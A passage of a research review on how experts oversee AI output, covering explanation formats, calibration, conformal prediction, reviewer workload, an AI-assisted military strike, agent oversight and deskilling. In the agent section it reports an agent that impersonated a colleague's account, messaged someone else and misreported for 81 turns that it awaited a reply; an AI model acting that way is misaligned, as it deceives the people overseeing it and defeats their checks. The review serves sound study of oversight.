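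Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI, 7.2 above the group with a single diagnosis and 9.7 above the group with a ranked list. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the ranked list, it counts agreement with the first diagnosis. It gives ranges because the model's explanation could be right or wrong independently of its diagnosis.

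| Format | Model's own accuracy | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses far less often when the model gave step-by-step reasoning than when it listed five possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify the model's errors, and they suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis. Compared with a single diagnosis, the reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making them readier to accept correct answers.

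The model's own accuracy also differed between formats, so some of the benefit came from better advice. The researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed the model's answer. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

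Radiologists in the single-diagnosis and step-by-step groups disagreed with roughly 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses. This looks better than most catch rates in other experiments, but the radiologists typed their own diagnoses, so they could disagree with the model and still be wrong.

Changing only the layout of an explanation has shown less promise. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung conditions with a conversational AI. The AI explained its suggestions with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and the researchers varied how often the suggestions were wrong. Each practitioner diagnosed 40 cases, choosing from three options for each.

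Accuracy was between 95.5% and 97.3% in all four formats, with no significant difference. These scores are so high that the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Trust varied much more, from 3.02 out of 5 for tables to 4.17 for highlighted text, although physicians were about equally accurate with both. A vendor's survey showing that doctors trust an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the explanation helps them catch errors.

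The physicians took longer with the less reliable AI than with the more reliable one (an average of 102 seconds per case versus 88), which may reflect extra checking. With the decision tree, the time rose from 79 to 107 seconds. The less reliable AI still lowered their accuracy, from 97.5% to 95.5%.

Designers can also withhold part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest, which is a broader form of cognitive forcing. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on lay participants, 264 who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Full explanations may have made the answers to these tasks easy to verify, which is harder to achieve for a diagnosis.

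### Prompts to be careful

The simplest change is to tell reviewers that the AI can be wrong. The EduPanel reviewers had read such a warning and still missed more than half of the planted errors. That study had no group without the warning, so it can't show whether the warning helped.

A more specific prompt has done better. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All 72 had training in the use of AI, which had not been enough to protect physicians in an earlier trial.

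Half of the physicians also received a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented while leaving people free to decide. A line at the top of the screen gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light warned about the particular case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was between that level and 100%, and green at 100%.

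Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (range 1.4 to 13.9). The score combined the quality of the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The nudge therefore improved the physicians' work, but the score doesn't measure how many more of the planted errors they caught.

The traffic light directs reviewers' attention to the cases that other models flag as doubtful, rather than only asking for care. The trial tested it together with the accuracy figure, so the results do not show which of them helped. The planted errors may also have made the test easier than real use. Other models may detect an error that a researcher inserted but make the same mistakes as a similar model, and the light could then be green beside a wrong answer.

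### Which changes have support

| Design change | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Some support in experts** | | |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | 72 physicians | Better diagnostic reasoning |
| Step-by-step reasoning instead of a ranked list | 101 radiologists | More accurate diagnoses, and fewer wrong ones followed |
| **Support only in trainees or lay people** | | |
| Judging before seeing the advice | 160 trainee teachers | Better answers when the advice was misleading |
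| Partial explanation instead of none | 264 and 210 lay participants | Less reliance on wrong suggestions |
| Flagging an error without having to correct it | 2,784 crowd workers | More errors caught, but more correct figures rejected |
| **No benefit in at least one test** | | |
| Judging before seeing the advice | 48 physicians and final-year medical students | No improvement as the AI failed |
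| Changing the layout of explanations | 22 general practitioners | No detectable effect on accuracy |
| Bonus for accuracy | 2,784 crowd workers | No meaningful effect |

The two design changes supported by studies of experts each rest on a single experiment with written cases. Evidence from routine work is even scarcer. After Penda Health made its alerts faster and coached its clinicians, the clinicians left fewer warnings unresolved. But the AI was checking the clinicians' work, so the same measures might not help experts catch the AI's errors.

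## Telling the reviewer how uncertain the model is

The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues marked whole recommendations as doubtful. A reviewer deciding what to check needs more detail about which part of the output is doubtful, how doubtful it is, and why.

A long answer can mix well-established facts with a guess. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers then have to work out which uncertain passages matter for the task and what to do about them. The right response depends on the reason for the uncertainty, which a bare score such as "70% confident" doesn't identify. If a laboratory result is missing, the reviewer can order the test. If the evidence is ambiguous, such as a faint shadow on an X-ray, a colleague's opinion may help. If the case is unlike anything in the model's training data, the reviewer should give little weight to the answer or its confidence score.

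*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is complex or badly placed, and instead treat the output as simply right or wrong.

### Measuring whether the confidence is accurate

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The table shows 200 answers from a model at two levels of confidence.

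| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 10 points | 0.17 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 points | 0.24 |
| All answers | 200 | 140 | 5 points (average) | 0.205 |

The calibration gap is the difference between stated confidence and the share of right answers within a band. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and confident errors raise the score the most. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81.

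Suppose a second model attaches 70% confidence to all 200 answers and also gets 140 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than the overconfident first model's.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws this distinction between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong. A common measure of the second is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%. The first model in the example scores 62%, and published results for language models on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 70% and 85%.

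### Conformal prediction

A model can also show uncertainty by returning a set of candidate answers. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the right answer. Their average size matters too, because a set that lists every possible answer has 100% coverage but is useless to the reviewer. *MRC-Net* reports a test on photographs of plant diseases in which a model's first choice was right only 39% of the time, but its sets had 91% coverage with an average of 2.7 diseases each.

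Conformal prediction is a way of building sets with a chosen level of coverage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain a common version, which works as follows for 90% coverage:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers that played no part in training the model, say 99 of them. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
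3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. (The general rule is to add one to the number of cases, multiply by the coverage wanted and round up.) Suppose that this score is 0.85.
4. For a new case, list every answer that scores 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient a 55% probability of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure, 10% of a blood clot and 5% of something else, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 92%, the set contains only pneumonia.

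If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This 90% chance holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, though a poor model will tend to produce larger sets.

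The 90% is an average across cases. If 900 of 1,000 patients have a common disease that the sets always include, and 100 have a rare disease that they always miss, coverage is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes misdescribe the guarantee as "personalized". No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data.

*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) shows that high overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one diagnosis. A system that labelled each record as Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism or healthy was right 89% of the time, but it recognised only 53 of the 513 records with atypical parkinsonism. Conformal sets, which can list several candidate labels, were built from the same models and included the right label for 503 of those records, but they listed an average of 1.8 of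 the three labels. Another method of building sets returned "healthy" as the only candidate for 24 people with a recorded disease. A hospital should therefore ask how often the sets include the right label for each diagnosis, as well as overall.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases, a given hospital's coverage could easily be 84% or 95%. With 1,000, it would usually be within two points of 90%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on calibration sets that are too small, because the usual guarantee holds for any size. The guarantee can also fail if the hospital's patients change after calibration.

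The method is also harder to apply when a language model writes a free-text report. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies it to medical multiple-choice questions, using the model's probability for each option, but a free-text report has no fixed list of options.

### Showing clinicians a number

There is little evidence on whether confidence scores improve expert decisions. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies that tested the effect of showing clinicians the AI's certainty. In one of them, diagnostic performance improved overall but fell when the AI was highly certain.

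Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to assess breast ultrasound images with an AI that was about 80% accurate. When the AI showed a top probability below 90%, clinicians took longer, and trusted and agreed with it slightly less, than when it showed no probability. They also report that high confidence made clinicians less accurate. That result is doubtful, because in their table a fall of 1.5 percentage points is significant and one of 8.7 points is far from significant, which suggests that the two p-values were swapped. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may also have affected the results.

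Clinicians can see an uncertainty score and still accept a wrong answer. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with uncertainty scores on the screen and agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans. Showing the uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds, but neither trust nor review time measures whether they caught more errors.

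Even an accurate confidence score may not help a reviewer who cannot resolve the uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions and struggled with the same cases as the AI.

Showing people where the model is uncertain is not enough either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 US adults without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each reasoning step, and others shading on each word. None of these displays improved accuracy, which was 62% to 65% with them and 66% without. Shading the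 words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring the steps led people to open fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt that the answer had already been checked.

### Phrases and fluent text

Language models also convey confidence through their wording, whether or not anyone intended it. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) argue in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* that fluent text usually sounds sure even when the model's internal certainty is low. A clinician may then feel that a question is settled and skip the second look or the call to a colleague that unease would have prompted.

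*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured this gap by comparing the models' confidence with that of people reading their explanations. When the researchers worded each explanation to match the model's confidence, the gap narrowed for all three models. Readers' confidence came closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

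Adding a label to the text has a weaker effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Among those who saw a label, percentage or phrase expressing confidence, high confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Whether the answer was correct made about the same difference.

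In interviews, Warren and colleagues found that people disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so she would not need to. A reviewer who assumed the same would skip the check.

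*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that general warnings reduced people's trust in language models for health information but didn't change how confident they were in their own decisions about when to rely on one. Pointing to evidence looks more promising. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, stated confidence was a weak predictor of whether they switched to the AI's answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

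### Sets of answers and refusals

The clearest test of prediction sets used members of the public. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to identify objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of names in sentences. Participants worked with no help, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set that had about the same coverage.

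People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed candidates on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three fixed candidates. But the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time on that task, and the model alone was also more accurate than the assisted people on names. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer.

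Experts may use a prediction set differently. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. A set can also include the right diagnosis when the model's first choice is wrong. In the cancer classification tests in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases the model misclassified. But the set doesn't show which label is most likely, so the reviewer still has to choose.

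A model can also return no answer, which at least spares the reviewer a misleading draft. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

When a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly, refusing to answer at low confidence discards many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives the example of a model that must discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, it would keep fewer than 375 right ones and about 20 wrong ones, leaving more than 600 cases for the expert. None of the experiments described here tested whether refusals improve expert decisions.

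### Reviewing only the low-confidence cases

Many organisations use confidence to decide which outputs an expert sees, as under the deferral rule. In the worked example, a reviewer who read only the answers given at 60% confidence would do half the work and see 40 of the 60 errors. The other 20 errors, in answers given at 90% confidence, would go out unchecked. An organisation can find out how common such errors are only by also checking a random sample of the confident outputs.

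In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) did both kinds of check. Their company's tool extracts details such as eligibility rules, doses and visit schedules from protocols, which set out how a clinical trial will run. They scored the tool on 23 protocols against a reference standard. For each item in the standard, GPT-5 compared one human answer with two from other models, produced a final version and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

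Human experts then checked the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 chosen at random from the rest. They agreed with GPT-5 on 35 of the 40 (87%) and on all 24. These figures describe the reference answers, not the extraction tool, whose best version coincidentally scored 87.8% against them.

Babaeipour and colleagues estimate from these checks that their reference standard is about as accurate as one made by two people working independently, but the samples are too small to support that. With no errors in 24 high-confidence items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%, almost the same as the 12.5% found among the low-confidence items. Even if GPT-5's confidence were unrelated to its errors, there would be a 9% chance that all five fell in the low-confidence group. So the results don't establish that low confidence picked out the harder items, or that confident errors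 were rare. Showing that fewer than 1% of the confident items were wrong would take about 300 random checks with no errors. If the experts saw GPT-5's choice before making their own, automation bias may also have raised their agreement with it.

In the same study, thirteen clinical research coordinators each extracted information from one protocol by hand and, for another, corrected a spreadsheet that an earlier version of the tool had filled in. The median time was 150 minutes by hand and 90 with the tool. Scores averaged about 63 out of 100 by hand and 73 with the tool.

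The same version of the tool had scored 69.6 on its own across all the protocols, so the coordinators' corrections may have added little, though the comparison is rough because the mix of items differed. Review seems to have helped most with eligibility rules, which scored 78 from the tool alone and 94 after correction. Requirements for trial sites scored 46 alone and only 50 after correction. A confidence score for each item, which Babaeipour and colleagues list as future work, might have helped the coordinators find those weak entries.

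### Words with fixed meanings

Intelligence analysts have long had trouble expressing uncertainty in words. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

US intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ties each expression of likelihood to a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale.

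| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

Because the same word has different ranges on the two scales, an AI report should print the range beside the word. The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgment, and to state the two in separate sentences. An AI draft could follow the same rule: "Pneumonia is likely (55–80%). Confidence in this estimate is low because no earlier X-ray was available." A fixed vocabulary doesn't make the model calibrated, so someone still has to check that the findings it labels "likely" are right 55% to 80% of the time.

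An organisation can test how clear its wording is by repeating Kent's question with sample outputs. Reviewers write down the probability they understood, mark the doubtful part and say what they would check next. If their probabilities vary widely or fall outside the intended range, the wording has failed, and a validation report can record this in one line.

Asking reviewers how confident they feel is a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task.

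## Workload, AI agents and the loss of reviewing skill

AI can easily produce more output than reviewers have time to check. Suppose a model produces 400 drafts a day and one reviewer has six hours to check them. That leaves 54 seconds per draft. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check only 72 drafts, or 18%.

The reviewer can approve all 400 drafts by skimming them. If a careful check catches 44% of errors, as in the experiment with teaching videos, carefully checking 72 randomly chosen drafts would find about 8% of the day's errors. Skimming all 400 could find more if many of the errors are obvious, but nobody can compare a draft with a long source file in 54 seconds. A manager can test whether careful checking was possible by multiplying the number of approvals by the time a careful check takes, then comparing the result with the hours worked. In this case, the approvals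 would have required more than 33 hours of work in a six-hour day.

### Making the work fit the time

An organisation can produce fewer drafts, check a sample, sort drafts by risk, let software do part of the checking or hire more reviewers. The table compares these options for 400 drafts from a model that is wrong 5% of the time, which means 20 errors. It assumes that a proper check catches 44% of errors, and that reviewers fix the errors they catch and introduce no new ones.

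| Arrangement | Drafts properly checked | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks a random sample | 72 of 400 | 18 |
| Software shortens each check to three minutes, and one reviewer checks a random sample | 120 of 400 | 17, minus any the software finds |
| One reviewer checks the riskiest drafts, which contain 60% of the errors | 72 of 400 | 15 |
| Six reviewers check everything | 400 of 400 | 11 |
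| The model produces only as many drafts as one reviewer can check | 72 of 72 | 2 |

Producing fewer drafts leaves the fewest errors, but the other 328 jobs must then be done another way or not at all. Checking a random sample removes fewer than two of the 20 errors. Sorting removes more if the risk score is good enough to justify the 60% assumed in the table.

Software can check anything that needs no judgment, such as whether the figures in a table add up or whether a cited document exists. One reviewer could check all 400 drafts only if software cut the time for each from five minutes to 54 seconds. Hiring six reviewers solves the time problem but may remove the reason for using AI, because an AI draft saves time only if an expert can check it faster than they could write it.

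### The Minab school strike

Military targeting is an extreme and contested case of review at speed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that about 120 children were killed. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

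US forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven system. It combined satellite images, drone footage, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield and generated attack options, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked on different targets at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

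Press reports give several explanations for the strike:

- **Outdated intelligence.** In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blame people rather than AI. Satellite images showed that the school had gained new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military.
- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen.
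- **Over-reliance on AI.** Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found excessive use of Maven to be a contributing cause, along with wrong intelligence and old images, according to the French-language article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that would not show how carefully anyone had checked the target. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, although Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the investigation had been nearly finished for months.

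The explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If reviewers saw only old data, extra time would have helped only if they had used it to look for newer evidence. If officials skipped a check that the system had prompted them to make, the pace of the campaign is a more likely cause. Until the findings are public, we can't conclude from this case that slower review would have saved the school.

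### When the output is a long series of actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing each action based on earlier results. The user receives a product, such as a spreadsheet or a filled shopping basket, and a record that may list hundreds of actions. An early mistake can affect everything that follows.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The AI model Claude labelled the runs, so these percentages depend on its judgment. Because the study covered only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents fail.

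In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only the latest entries would not have learned that the agent had never asked Alex.

A summary written by the agent doesn't solve this problem, because it can repeat the agent's mistake. In 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection, no agent produced the final answer. A content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued an answer instead. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a text search, so this count doesn't depend on Claude's labels.

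Organisations have often kept the problem manageable by keeping agents' runs short. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed answers about 86 systems in live or pilot use. Of these, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and not everyone answered every question, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for all organisations.

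The survey also dates from 2025, and agents can now handle longer tasks. Wang and colleagues cite a measure of task length based on how long the task would take a person. By that measure, the length of task that agents complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which would more than triple it in a year. With a ten-step limit, an organisation therefore forgoes more of the work agents could do as they improve.

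### How ordinary users check an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking an agent that browses the web. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent's screen showed its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised an AI agent doing everyday tasks and could step in at any time. One of nine pizza orders still came out wrong, as did five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed.

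The second study compared ways of summarising the record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the formats may not explain the whole gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

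In the third study, the researchers added a checklist to the full record, with links to the supporting text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | Display with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
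| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came only from accepting more right answers. The new display helped them find errors faster but also made them more confident when they missed one, like the programmers who were sure their code worked.

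The checklist may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. To catch such an error, a user has to look at the result directly, for example by opening the shopping basket instead of reading the log. Even with the checklist, participants took almost four minutes per answer, so at that pace one person could check fewer than 100 answers in six hours.

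### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users also do less of the work themselves, so they lose practice and know less about the state of a task when they have to take over.

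So far this is Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators, applied to AI agents. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues also predict a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can favour that kind of output, which makes the next review harder. They have not observed the whole loop in a working system.

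One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a whole plan. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't improve. In the coding-agent experiment, participants fixed many more hidden defects after they saw how their earlier programs had performed.

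Another objection is that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. The researchers agree that these are necessary but think they are not enough, because tired people may not read them and explanations can be wrong. The checklist study supports this reply.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the reviewer's job. Agents would ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, and would batch related changes. Employers would schedule breaks, divide long periods of oversight into shifts and have reviewers regularly work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors in the output to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. The researchers have not tested these measures together.

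### Colonoscopy without the AI

If using AI erodes expertise, experts should do worse without it than they did before they started using it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that marks growths.

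The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Zhou warns that unmeasured differences between the two patient groups could explain some of the fall. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Sánchez likewise treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

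*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
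|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Neither group differed significantly from its starting point after the AI was gone. But the uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, not much smaller than the Polish one. The study lasted well over a year, so the less experienced doctors may also have improved through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

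A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection over three years. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster after the AI was introduced, while those who found few showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of practice could again explain the improvement.

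### Law students who used AI first

In law, a randomised trial by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested whether AI leaves people with a poorer understanding of their material. About 100 upper-level law students took part, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They first read a set of legal sources and summarised the rules, with half the students using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half working without AI. Then all the students, working without AI, answered questions and wrote a memo applying the rules to a new case. Finally, they all used AI to revise the memo.

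Students who used AI for the summary produced summaries that were 50% to 70% better, and they also did better on the later unaided analysis, although the researchers had predicted they would do worse once they lost it. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that this later advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the summaries. This suggests that AI helped the students understand the rules, and that they kept this understanding. These students were told to check the output against the sources and ask follow-up questions, so the result may not apply to people who just copy an answer.

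The revision stage went less well. Students with weak memos tended to improve them, but those with strong ones often made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students, with about 20 minutes left in a three-hour session, accepted edits that made their writing less precise. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average. Every student used AI at this stage, so there was no comparison group to separate the two effects.

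A three-hour trial can't measure what happens over a career. Schwarcz still considers the long-term loss of skill a serious risk and is cautious about giving AI to first-year students, who haven't yet developed the skills to check it.

### Losing a skill and not using it

A doctor who has lost a skill needs to relearn it, but one who has only stopped using it may recover as soon as the AI is gone or they pay attention again. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this distinction could explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. An earlier experiment found that people's eyes moved less across the colonoscopy video when software marked the growths. The Polish doctors may have kept this narrower gaze when they worked without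 AI, although nobody tested that.

For a reviewer who uses AI every day, losing the skill to find a growth and no longer searching for one can have the same result. Someone who knows how to find a growth but isn't searching for it will miss it whenever the software does. The two problems need different remedies, since retraining restores lost knowledge but won't necessarily change how a person works beside the AI.

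The Polish study also casts some doubt on the idea that regular work without AI is enough to maintain reviewers' skill. Its doctors were already alternating between examinations with and without AI, so if the fall in detection was real, alternating did not prevent it.

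## What validation should measure besides accuracy

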